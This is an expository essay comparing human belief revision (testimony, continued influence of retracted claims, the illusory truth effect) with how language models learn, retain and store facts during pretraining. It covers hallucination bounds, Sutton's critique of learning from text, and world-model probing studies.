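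It is less clear what such a schema contains. *Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema* (2026) describes rats that learned to pair six flavours with six places in an eight-arm maze. Their performance rose from 18% on the first day to 56% on the tenth, mostly because they learned general habits, such as not returning to an arm they had already visited. A trained rat may therefore learn a new pair quickly partly because it knows how the task works. People, too, often remember facts more easily when they fit a schema, but *Consolidation Differentially Modulates Schema Effects on Memory for Items and Associations* (van Kesteren, Rijpkema and colleagues, 2013) reports that the benefit varies with the type of memory and the cue for recalling it.

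The registrar already knows that the museum has one director at a time, that the trustees appoint the director, and that the director signs the loan forms. When she hears Lindqvist's name, she only has to put him into a role she understands, and everything she knows about the role applies to him at once.

### Learning from what others say

Most people have never checked their own date of birth, the age of the universe or the existence of Burundi. Adults know most such facts because someone told them or wrote them down. Philosophers call this testimony. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* estimates that young children get most of what they learn from other people, by talking to them or watching them.

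In 2004 Melissa Koenig, Fabrice Clément and Paul Harris published an experiment on whom children trust, and its design became standard. A child watches two adults name familiar objects. One adult gets the names right and the other gets them wrong, for example by calling a ball a shoe. The adults then give different names to an object the child has never seen. Preschool children tend to accept the name given by the adult who was right before. According to *Investigating Sensitivity to Shared Information and Personal Experience*, children start to do this at about age three.

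Children give a speaker's track record more weight than age or accent, and seeing an adult be unreliable once can undo a young child's initial trust, according to *Preschoolers show less trust in physically disabled or obese informants*. Children also use worse cues, including disability and obesity. *Varieties of trust in preschoolers’ learning and practical decisions* lists attractiveness and group membership among the influences on whom they believe. Children also do more than try to avoid error. In *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption* (2026), they could learn from speakers who had made informative claims of unknown accuracy or from speakers who had stated only tautologies, which are true by definition. By age five, they clearly preferred the informative speakers.

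It is less clear whether young children notice when several speakers all got their information from the same place. Readers face the same problem with written sources. If forty websites copy one press release that names Okafor as director, they provide little more evidence than the press release alone, but a reader has to know where the websites got the claim to recognize this.

People can remember a claim without remembering where it came from. Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay argued in 1993 that people usually infer the source from the memory's other features, such as the sound of a voice or the look of a room, and from what seems plausible. They seldom store the source as a label attached to the memory. As a result, they can easily misremember a rumour from a café as an announcement at a meeting. Such mistakes matter most when a source turns out to be unreliable. People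 who learn that a colleague makes things up can go back and doubt what he told them, but only the claims they remember hearing from him.

### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (1975), Ross, Lepper and Hubbard tested what happens when people learn that the evidence for a belief was worthless. They gave participants an unfamiliar task, telling real suicide notes from fake ones, and then told them how well they had done. Afterwards, they explained that the scores were invented and that success or failure had been assigned at random. Across two experiments, with 60 high-school students and 144 undergraduates, people who had "succeeded" continued to rate their ability higher than people who had "failed". In the second experiment, observers who had watched both the test and the explanation also kept their false impressions.

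One explanation is that people look for causes. A student who hears that she is good at the task might remember that her friends confide in her, and decide that she must be perceptive about feelings. When the experimenter withdraws the score, she still remembers her friends confiding in her, and this still seems to support her conclusion. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* (2023) cites studies in which a belief persisted more when people wrote down reasons for the claim, and less when they wrote down reasons for an alternative. Ross and colleagues found that people generally gave up their mistaken views of themselves when the experimenter also explained how false impressions persist.

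More recent studies suggest that a careful explanation often corrects a false belief. In *Unringing the bell* (2024), researchers persuaded 52% of participants that an event had happened to them when it had not. Immediately after the researchers told them the truth, 6.8% still believed in the event, as did 8% of those who replied three days later. In *Debriefing works* (2023), people who had learned that some news stories were fake found those stories less believable a week later than new fake stories. Some still remembered the events as if they had happened, so a person can stop believing a memory without losing it. Beliefs about political content are harder to correct. *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* (2024) found that standard explanations often failed on partisan claims, while detailed corrections that participants had to affirm brought beliefs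 back to where they would have been without the false claims. The researchers had not yet tested whether that effect lasted.

### The warehouse fire

In the experiments by Ross and colleagues, people kept a belief about themselves, for which they could find other support. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert showed in 1994 that a retracted claim can affect reasoning even about a fictional event. Their participants read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. Some participants read that cans of oil paint and gas cylinders had been in a closet where the fire might have started, then read a correction saying the closet had been empty. Others learned from the start that it was empty. Both groups remembered the story about equally well, but those who had read the correction were more likely to explain the fire by the paint and gas. Researchers call this the continued influence effect.

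Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false*, repeated the experiment online with a French translation. Participants read fifteen messages, with the false report in the sixth and its correction in the thirteenth. They then answered six questions, such as where the explosions had probably happened, by dividing ten points among four answers to each, one of which fitted the false report. The 21 people who had read the report gave those answers an average of 21.7 points out of 60, and the 23 people in the control group gave them 15.8. Dividing the points evenly would give 15, so the control group showed almost no preference for the paint and gas.

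The difference between the groups was 0.69 standard deviations, less than half the 1.52 in the original study. With only 44 participants, the estimate is also very uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 1.29). An earlier replication, *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2019), found no such difference. Its control group read the correction, which said that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas had been empty, and then referred to the paint and gas as often as the group that had read the original claim. Connor Desai and Reimers still interpreted this as continued influence, because they thought mentioning the paint was enough to suggest the idea. Laurent and colleagues reply that the correction may simply have worked.

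Misinformation seems to have a small effect after it is corrected. In *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections on average did not quite remove the effect of misinformation. The remaining correlation was −0.05, which for two groups of equal size is about a tenth of a standard deviation, and it was only just statistically significant. Corrections worked better when they were coherent and came from whoever had spread the false claim. They worked less well when people had heard the claim several times, had believed it for a while, or had got it from a credible source.

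The effect may also depend on the subject. *Did he or didn't he?* (2025) tested for it in people's impressions of a person after the researchers withdrew a damaging claim about him, and found a small effect in one experiment and none in two others. Researchers disagree about how well corrections work for scientific topics. L. H. Butler and colleagues (2025) disputed an earlier meta-analysis and argued that corrections are effective. Chan and Albarracin (2025) defended their own work in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*.

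*Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* compares the two main explanations. The false claim and the correction may compete in memory, so that someone who recalls only the claim reasons from it. Or the reader may have built a mental picture in which the paint and gas caused the fire, and a bare retraction leaves that picture without a cause. The second explanation fits the finding that corrections work better when they supply another cause, such as arson. It also suggests that the registrar had an easy case, because the trustees told her who the new director was. A notice saying only that Okafor had left would have given her nobody to think of instead.

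### Repetition

People also come to believe things because they have seen or heard them before. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino gave people a mix of true and false statements and asked them to rate how likely each was to be true. They repeated the exercise two and four weeks later, mixing statements from the first session with new ones. *That's just like, your opinion, man* reports that people gave higher ratings to statements they had already seen, including the false ones. This became known as the illusory truth effect.

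The illusory truth effect, in which people rate repeated statements as truer than new ones, has replicated well. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance and recruited 608 people. Repeated statements got an average truth rating of 4.52 and new ones 4.14, and there was a difference whether the second session came immediately or a day, a week or a month later. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people some statements as many as 27 times and found that perceived truth rose with the number of exposures.

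People tend to find a statement more believable when it is repeated. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished. Knowing the subject gives little protection. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (2024) found that repetition made climate-sceptical claims more believable even to people who accepted climate science. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process and people take this ease as a sign of truth. This shortcut is often reasonable because true claims tend to be repeated more, but it fails when the repetition comes from copying.

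How much repetition increases belief in a statement depends heavily on what people do when they first encounter it. Ye and colleagues put the effect of repetition on later truth ratings at 0.10 in studies where people judged the statement's truth straight away, compared with 0.42 where they did an unrelated task. When a cue at the first encounter indicated that a statement was false, the effect reversed slightly, to −0.18, so people rated repeated statements as less true than new ones. Cues about an unreliable source seemed to work particularly well, although that estimate comes from only 16 results. Ye and colleagues note that such cues may help only people who remember them when they later judge the statement.

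### What to compare

These findings make the registrar a more realistic standard for a language model than a perfect reasoner would be. If a model learns of Lindqvist's appointment and still occasionally answers "Okafor", that alone would not show that it has no belief about the director, because people also reason from retracted claims, even when they remember the retraction. How far the model or the registrar departs from ideal rational revision is a separate question.

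A comparison should measure how much exposure the model needs before it gives the new name in response to unfamiliar phrasings of the question, since the registrar needed only one announcement. It should also test whether the model can connect the claim with its source. If the trustees announced that the letter naming Lindqvist was a forgery, the registrar would know which of her beliefs to reconsider. When she sends a loan form to Okafor by mistake, it comes back unsigned, and she can learn from that even if no colleague has noticed the error. A model with fixed weights cannot learn this way from one conversation to the next.

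## Whether predicting text is learning about the world

In pretraining, the training program compares a language model's prediction with the next token of a document. If the document is wrong about the museum, training pushes the model towards the error, and the model gets nothing like the unsigned loan form that alerts the registrar to her mistake. What a model can learn about the museum depends on how accurate the documents are and how much of the world it has to represent to predict them well.

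### What the loss rewards

Suppose that 100 training documents contain the words "The Alder Museum opened in", followed by a year. The museum opened in 1911, but an old guidebook printed 1901 and other writers copied it, so 70 of the documents give 1901 and only 30 give 1911. Treat each year as a single token, and let the model assign probability $p$ to 1901 and $1-p$ to 1911. The average loss over the documents, which researchers call the cross-entropy, is

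$$L(p) = -0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p).$$

Its derivative is $-0.7/p + 0.3/(1-p)$, which is zero at $p = 0.7$. The loss is lowest there, at about 0.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A model that gave the correct year a probability of 99% would have a loss of 0.7 × 4.61 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 3.23, so training would move it away from the correct year. Too much confidence in the majority also raises the loss, to 1.39 for a model that gave 1901 a probability of 99%.

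The same holds for any number of possible tokens. If token $i$ follows in a share $q_i$ of the documents and the model gives it probability $p_i$, then

$$-\sum_i q_i \log p_i = -\sum_i q_i \log q_i + \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

The first term on the right depends only on the text. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when every $p_i$ equals $q_i$. So the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text.

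The Brier payment rule is similar, because a person does best under it by reporting her real credence. But her payment depends on whether a claim is true, while the model's loss depends on what a document says next. A probability of 0.7 for 1901 is an excellent estimate of how often writers give that year for the museum's opening, but a poor credence that the museum opened then.

The model's prediction also depends on everything earlier in the document, including any source named there. Suppose that 30 of the 100 documents cite the museum's archive, and 28 of those give 1911, while 68 of the other 70 give 1901. The best prediction is then 93% for 1911 after a mention of the archive and 97% for 1901 elsewhere, and the average loss falls from 0.61 to 0.16. Training therefore pushes the model to learn which sources go with which claims. Ravfogel and colleagues' small model learned to separate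 true from false statements through a similar regularity, because true statements clustered together in its data and so did false ones.

A model can learn to tell the sources apart without learning which one is right. If the museum had opened in 1901, every number in the example would be the same. A model might learn that the archive is reliable from other text, such as historians correcting guidebooks by citing archives. But the pretraining loss on these documents does not train the model to prefer the archive's answer when a user asks for the year without mentioning a source.

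### Facts that appear only once

A model can also produce false statements after training on text that contains none. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, start from a method dating back to Alan Turing for estimating what a sample has missed. If 20% of the facts in a large sample occur only once, about 20% of the facts in further text from the same source will be missing from the sample.

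A good predictor has to give some probability to these unseen facts. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a woman named Alexa Wilkins having a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. People write many sentences like this, so a model that predicts text well must give them a fair amount of probability, but its training data doesn't include what most people had for lunch. When the model generates such a sentence, it has to fill in a name and a meal, and the result is almost always false.

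Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". They prove that, with probability of at least 99%,

$$e \ge s - \delta - \frac{2}{W} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

Here $e$ is the model's error rate, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $s$ is the share of those examples whose question is answered nowhere else in the training data. $W$ is the number of possible wrong answers to a question (the smallest number, if questions differ), and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong answers. If 20% of birthdays appear once among 100 million examples and the model is perfectly calibrated, the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, so the model gets at least 18% of birthdays wrong. The errors need not fall on the birthdays that appeared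 once. The share of birthdays that appeared once only indicates how many the model never saw.

The proof assumes that the training text is free of errors and that the facts follow no pattern, so that knowing one person's birthday doesn't help predict another's. The result is also informative only if $\delta$ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it small, because a model with a large $\delta$ could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities. They reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning.

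These assumptions limit what the result explains. Arithmetic follows rules, so a model can work out sums it has never seen. Published papers usually appear in many places, so Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to invent references, although models have often done so. They suggest that limited capacity may be one cause. Errors in the training text, such as the guidebook's 1901, add to those the bound covers.

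A calibrated model that does not know a birthday should spread its probability over many dates. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different dates, all wrong. The model's uncertainty showed in the variation between answers, though each answer looked confident.

Kalai and colleagues blame post-training and the tests that developers use. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing. They propose telling models the penalty for a wrong answer in advance. For example, if a model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure, a wrong answer would lose nine points. They also stress that a system need not make such errors. A program that looked up a fixed set of answers and otherwise said "I don't know" would make none, but it would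 be very bad at predicting text.

### Sutton's argument from experience

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, doubts that a model learns facts about the world from text at all. He made the case at length in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

Sutton holds that a learner's knowledge consists of claims about its continuing stream of sensations, actions and rewards, such as which events follow which and what will happen if it does something. The learner can test each claim against what happens next. He argues that a language model instead learns from examples of what people said in various situations, so it can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. It does not change when something unexpected follows its output, so in his view it has no ground truth, meaning no standard for the right thing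 to say. Sutton even denies that pretraining gives a model useful prior knowledge, because prior knowledge is an initial belief about what is true, which requires a ground truth.

Sutton had already described an alternative with David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes agents that learn over months or years from the consequences of their actions. At present, people often rate a model's answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton would prefer a reward that depends on the result, so that people who ate the cake would score a recipe, rather than an expert who only read it. They warn that a model trained to imitate human reasoning inherits the mistakes in that reasoning. A model trained on the thought of a thousand years ago might have explained physical events in theistic terms, and they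 argue that people got past such explanations only by testing ideas against the world.

In 2026 Sutton repeated the argument in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, alongside Javed, with whom he founded the company Oak Lab. He says people correct a language model's knowledge during post-training and then freeze it. He and Javed think this cannot keep the knowledge correct, because the world is so much more complex than any learner that the learner must always update its approximations for the part of the world it is in.

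Patel's most direct reply is that next-token prediction already consists of predicting what comes next and updating on the surprise. Sutton answers that the next token is what the model should say, not how the world responds to what it says. They seem to be describing different stages of a model's life. In pretraining, the next token is an outcome the model did not choose, and the weights change when it is surprising. The model therefore has a ground truth in training, but only about documents. After release, the model generates the next token itself, and no document supplies the right one. It could assign a low probability to the user's reply, but its weights would not change. Patel points out that models do change course within a single answer, for example after detecting a mistake in a mathematical argument, but this does not change the weights either.

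Frozen weights are a good reason to doubt that a model can keep its knowledge up to date, but a weaker reason to deny that it has any. Patients with damage to the hippocampus struggle to form new memories, but their memories of childhood still count as knowledge. Sutton could reply that they acquired those memories from experience. His argument would then depend on how the model learned, and the freezing of its weights would be a separate objection. That objection also doesn't apply to every system. Javed mentions Cursor's models, which continue to learn from users, though he considers it inefficient to pool feedback from thousands of people when one user wants to teach the model something specific.

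Patel also objects that people learn much from others. He cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt seals in the Arctic and make the meat safe to eat, so each generation must imitate its elders. Sutton accepts this but calls it a small addition to trial and error, and says that school is too recent and unusual to be a model for learning in general. In the 2026 interview he adds that a teacher can tell a child that the capital of France is Paris, but not which muscles to move to say "Paris".

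This last point is right about pronunciation, but the child still learned the fact by being told. The registrar learned most of what she knows about the world beyond her own life in the same way. Sutton's side accepts this kind of learning too. Javed says that exposure to human culture would be part of an agent's experience, and Silver and Sutton remark in a footnote that a dog learns entirely from experience even though people are part of it. If hearing a statement counts as experience, it is hard to rule out reading one. Still, unlike a model in pretraining, the registrar at the staff meeting knew who was speaking, could have asked a question, and would soon act on what she heard.

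Recent practice has most strengthened the reply that models now do learn from consequences. Patel gives the example of models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after training that rewarded correct solutions. Sutton thinks mathematics is a special case, because solving a problem means working out what follows from given assumptions, whereas the behaviour of the physical world has to be learned by observing it. But his essay with Silver counts the theorem-proving system AlphaProof as an early case of learning from experience, because it started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. The essay also includes coding systems that run their programs and observe the results.

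These rewards depend on what happens rather than on what a person would have written, so they meet Sutton's objection that a language model has no right thing to say, but only where a checker exists. A proof checker cannot verify who runs the Alder Museum. A developer could reward the answer "Lindqvist", but would have to supply the name, and the model would again be learning what people say. An agent that sent the museum's loan forms and got them back unsigned would be learning about the director from experience, provided that someone used the result to train it.

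### Othello, Manhattan and the planets

Patel also replies that predicting trillions of tokens of human text requires building a model of the world the text describes. Sutton answers that a system can copy people who have such a model without having one itself. Researchers have tested this in small worlds whose rules they know completely. They usually train a network only on sequences from such a world, then check whether it has recovered the rules.

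In 2022 Li and colleagues trained networks on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The training data never included the board, but the networks still predicted legal moves, and a probe could recover the positions of the pieces from the networks' activations. This suggested that a network can learn the hidden state of a world from a list of moves because knowing the state helps to predict the next move.

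*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows why legal moves are weak evidence of a world model. In a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, played until the board is full, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full. Very different positions can also allow the same next move. A better test compares whole continuations. The network should accept the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same position, and different continuations after two that lead to different positions.

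Vafa and colleagues applied this test to networks trained on directions between the pickup and dropoff points of Manhattan taxi rides. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from shortest routes, one from routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic, and one from random walks. All three almost always predicted a legal turn, and a probe could recover the current intersection more than 90% of the time. The table gives each network's score for treating two routes to the same place alike, where 1 is perfect, and the share of journeys the network completed validly when the researchers sometimes replaced its chosen turn with another legal one.

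| Training routes | Same place treated alike | No detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest with simulated traffic | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The first network found the true shortest path, the task it was trained for, on 97% of new journeys, but a few unexpected turns were enough to make it fail. The researchers also reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes, and it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Occasional mistakes in the routes did not explain these flaws, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to correct routes, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

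The random-walk network still handled detours well, and varied data also helped in Othello. The network trained on championship games failed the new tests and broke down when the researchers forced unusual moves, while the one trained on artificial games passed and went on to play almost perfectly. Champions avoid most legal moves, so a network can predict their games without learning what happens after a bad move. Similarly, text about the museum rarely describes what would happen if the trustees appointed two directors at once.

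Vafa and colleagues also tested large language models on seating puzzles with three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed all the seats. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers for each set about which further clues were possible, and it scored only 0.21 out of 1 for treating the two sets alike. GPT-4 and the other models tested are now several generations old, so these results are poor evidence about current systems. Newer models would have to be tested separately for this gap between solving a problem and representing it consistently.

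Another test is how a network uses its knowledge when it has to learn something new. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law makes proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun and $r$ is the distance between them. The network predicted the forces poorly. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, they got a different, meaningless one for each of five samples of solar systems, including $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

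The study found a related failure in Othello. Networks fine-tuned to draw the board often drew a wrong board that had exactly the same legal next moves as the true one. They had apparently kept the information needed to predict the next move and lost much of the rest. This is expected from the training loss, because distinguishing two boards lowers the loss only if the difference between them affects what comes next. That difference may affect moves much later in the game, so a perfect predictor would need to track it, but a very good predictor can do well without tracking it.

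Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the design of the orbit experiment caused much of its result. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so the network began training with no information about which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network and found that it had learned this only partly. A circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. A network that cannot work out distances reliably is unlikely to find a law that depends on them.

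They replaced the tokens with ordinary numbers and added noise to the training data, so that small errors would not build up as the network predicted one position after another. Networks trained in this way fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Johannes Kepler had done before Newton. To get closer to Newton, Liu and colleagues also limited how far back the network could look. In Newton's physics, two recent positions are enough to predict the next one. For short time steps $\Delta t$, with the sun at the origin,

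$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} - GM\,\frac{\mathbf{r}_t}{|\mathbf{r}_t|^3}\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$, $M$ is the sun's mass and $G$ is the gravitational constant. A network that sees a long stretch of an orbit can fit an ellipse and continue it. With only the last few positions available, Liu and colleagues report, the network developed internal representations of the gravitational force.

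So prediction can produce a model of the underlying forces, which counts against Sutton's claim if he means it about prediction in general. But the result depended on choices by people who already knew the law they hoped to find. Low loss alone did not favour Newton's model over Kepler's, because both predict orbits well. Language models also need long contexts, so their developers cannot simply shorten the context to encourage better explanations.

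Two models of the museum could differ in the same way. One might have learned that Okafor's name follows the word "director", and the other that the museum has one director at a time, who signs the loan forms. The two could have almost the same loss on documents written before March, but they would give different answers about who signs the forms once someone taught them that Lindqvist had taken over.

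## How a fact gets into a model's weights

Suppose a developer pretrains a new model in the summer on text that includes the trustees' announcement of Lindqvist's appointment. The announcement contributes to one adjustment of the weights. Researchers can measure how much a model learns from one such adjustment, and how much of that it retains, if they use a fact that cannot have appeared in its earlier training data.

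### Gains and losses during pretraining

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, had GPT-4 write 120 passages about things that do not exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They took partly trained versions of OLMo, the predecessor of Olmo 3, and resumed pretraining with these passages added to the usual text. The models saw 40 passages once, another 40 ten times verbatim, and the last 40 in ten different wordings, with 100 training steps between exposures. At each step, the researchers measured the log probability of the phrase that correctly completed each test sentence. Some test sentences were copied from a passage, some reworded it, and others required the model to combine several statements from the passage.

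After an exposure, the log probability rose within a few dozen steps and then fell as training moved on to other text. It did not fall all the way back before the next exposure, so the gains accumulated. They were largest for sentences copied from the passage and smallest for those that combined several statements.

Small gains can add up over repeated exposures. In an invented example, a model gives "Lindqvist" a probability of 0.001, and raising that to 0.5 takes an increase of about 6.2 in log probability. If each exposure left a lasting gain of 0.3, the model would need 21 exposures.

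To measure forgetting, Chang and colleagues calculated $R(t)$, the share of the total gain that remained $t$ steps after the last peak. It fell roughly in line with the logarithm of time:

$$R(t_2) - R(t_1) \approx -a \log\frac{t_2}{t_1}.$$

For the model with 7 billion weights, $a$ was between 0.14 and 0.26. The numbers fit base-10 logarithms. With $a = 0.2$, a model that still had its whole gain after one step would keep 60% of it after 100 steps, 20% after 10,000 and none after 100,000.

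The researchers extended these lines and estimated that the larger model would lose its gains completely after another 70 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens. They suggest that a model never learns a fact that appears less than once in that many tokens, however long training lasts. If the limit were 100 billion tokens, a fact would have to appear about 60 times, evenly spaced, in the 5.93 trillion tokens used to pretrain the smaller Olmo 3 model. Okafor's name, which appears on hundreds of pages, would easily meet that requirement, but Lindqvist's would not, because it appears only on a staff page and in two news items.

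The limit is a long extrapolation, because the researchers followed forgetting for only about 1,500 steps, or 6 billion tokens. They also measured probabilities and did not check when a model would give the right answer. *LMEnt* (2025) broadly supports their account, since its model kept learning and forgetting real facts throughout pretraining, but how often a fact appeared did not fully explain whether the model learned it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that models become able to recall a fact and to recognise it at different points in training, so a single learning curve does not capture both.

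Larger models gained more from each exposure, but longer training did not increase the gain. A model trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more from a new passage than one trained on 170 billion. The registrar's knowledge of the museum, by contrast, made Lindqvist's appointment easy to learn. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because little in ordinary text prepares a model for Martian politics.

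### The plateau before the first facts

All of these models had already been trained on a great deal of text before they were trained on the invented passages. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) instead trained small models from random weights on biographies of invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The researchers varied the wording of the biographies and tested the models on each person using sentence forms that they had not used for that person in training.

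The models first learned which attributes were common overall. Then they stopped improving for a while, predicting a person's employer about as well as someone who knew how many people each company employed but nothing about that person. They learned who worked where only after this plateau, whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data.

Zucchet and colleagues attribute the plateau to attention, the part of the network that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. To predict an employer, the model has to use the person's name. Until attention reliably carries information from the name to the point of prediction, errors about the employer mostly adjust weights unrelated to the name. To test this, they trained a new model with the attention patterns of a model that had already passed the plateau, and the plateau disappeared.

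The plateau was also shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, although the models learned facts about the rarer people more slowly. Training first on a small group and then on everyone worked better than training on an even or uneven mixture. A model could therefore learn about an obscure museum director partly by using mechanisms it developed from text about famous people.

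As the models began to learn facts about individuals, they also began to confidently assign wrong attributes to people who were not in the training data, though they were less confident about these people than about those in the data.

### Reciting a fact and answering a question

A model may complete the sentence in the trustees' announcement correctly and still fail to answer a question about who runs the museum. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) produced this failure with invented biographies, which Zucchet and colleagues later adapted. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model with 124 million weights on 100,000 biographies, one for each person, and showed it each biography 540 times. A typical one gave Anya Briar Forger's date of birth, followed by her home town, university, degree subject, employer and place of work.

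The model could recite the biographies, getting the first token of each fact right more than 99% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people to teach it the format, and asked it about the other half. It answered 9.7% correctly. A larger model with more training also failed, but variety in the original text helped.

| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Correct answers |
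|---|---|
| One, with the facts always in the same order | 9.7% |
| One, with the facts in random order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, with the facts always in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in random order | 96.6% |

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the cause by training probes on the model's activations at different points in a biography. When each person had one biography in a fixed order, a probe could hardly predict the employer until just before the employer's name. The model had apparently learned which employer followed a particular birthday, town, university and degree. A question that gives only the person's name includes none of those details. After training on varied biographies, the probes could predict all six facts almost as soon as the name appeared.

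Forty websites that copy one press release therefore add little evidence, and they also do little to help a model connect the museum with its director in other sentences. In a related result, Chang and colleagues found that identical copies raised the probability more at first, but the models forgot them faster, and by the end of the experiment the gain from varied wordings was nearly as large.

Not every fact needs its own set of paraphrases. When Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, accuracy on questions about the original people, who still had only one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding text from Wikipedia and books instead did not help, so the added text had to resemble the original biographies. Zucchet and colleagues' plateau partly explains this, because frequently mentioned people can help a model learn to recall facts about everyone.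 Mixing questions and answers into pretraining also worked, with 86.6% accuracy from one biography per person. Developers now do something similar, such as including question-answering data in Olmo 3's later pretraining, so a current model should fail in this way less often than the first row of the table suggests.

In later work, Zucchet and colleagues also found that models needed enough variation in the text to learn facts rather than just memorize sentences. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) lists the effect of varied text among the field's main findings. Even with varied text, a model that can name the museum's director may still fail to name the museum when given the director's name.

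### How much fits

A model could also fail to learn a fact because it has no room to store it. Researchers measure this capacity in bits, and one bit distinguishes two equally likely possibilities. The invented birthdays have 67,200 possible dates (200 years × 12 months × 28 days), so specifying one takes about 16 bits. A whole biography, excluding the name, takes about 47.6 bits according to *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025).

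In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models of many sizes on biographies of up to 20 million such people and found that the models could store about 2 bits per weight. At that rate, a biography would need about 24 weights, although the model does not set aside particular weights for it. A model with 7 billion weights could store 14 billion bits, which the researchers estimate is more than the factual content of English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

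Models stored 2 bits of knowledge per weight only when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, they stored about 1 bit per weight. These counts apply to filling a model to capacity, and a single fact may need fewer exposures. Capacity also fell to about 0.7 bits per weight when the researchers compressed each trained weight to 4 bits.

Irrelevant text did more damage. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were useless and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the useless text. Putting the same special token before every useful biography reduced this drop from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The researchers compare the token to a web address such as wikipedia.org at the start of a page. Training led the models to store more of what followed the token, although they were given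 no explicit indication that it marked useful text.

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues estimated a higher capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight. This need not conflict with Allen-Zhu and Li's figure, because Morris and colleagues measured how much random data a model could memorise, with no patterns to learn, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts about people. Lu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a model would need about a trillion weights to memorise all the facts in the Wikidata database, according to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). That may be too pessimistic, because *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) points out that Lu and colleagues trained for at most 200 passes, although their own analysis showed recall improving up to 1,000.

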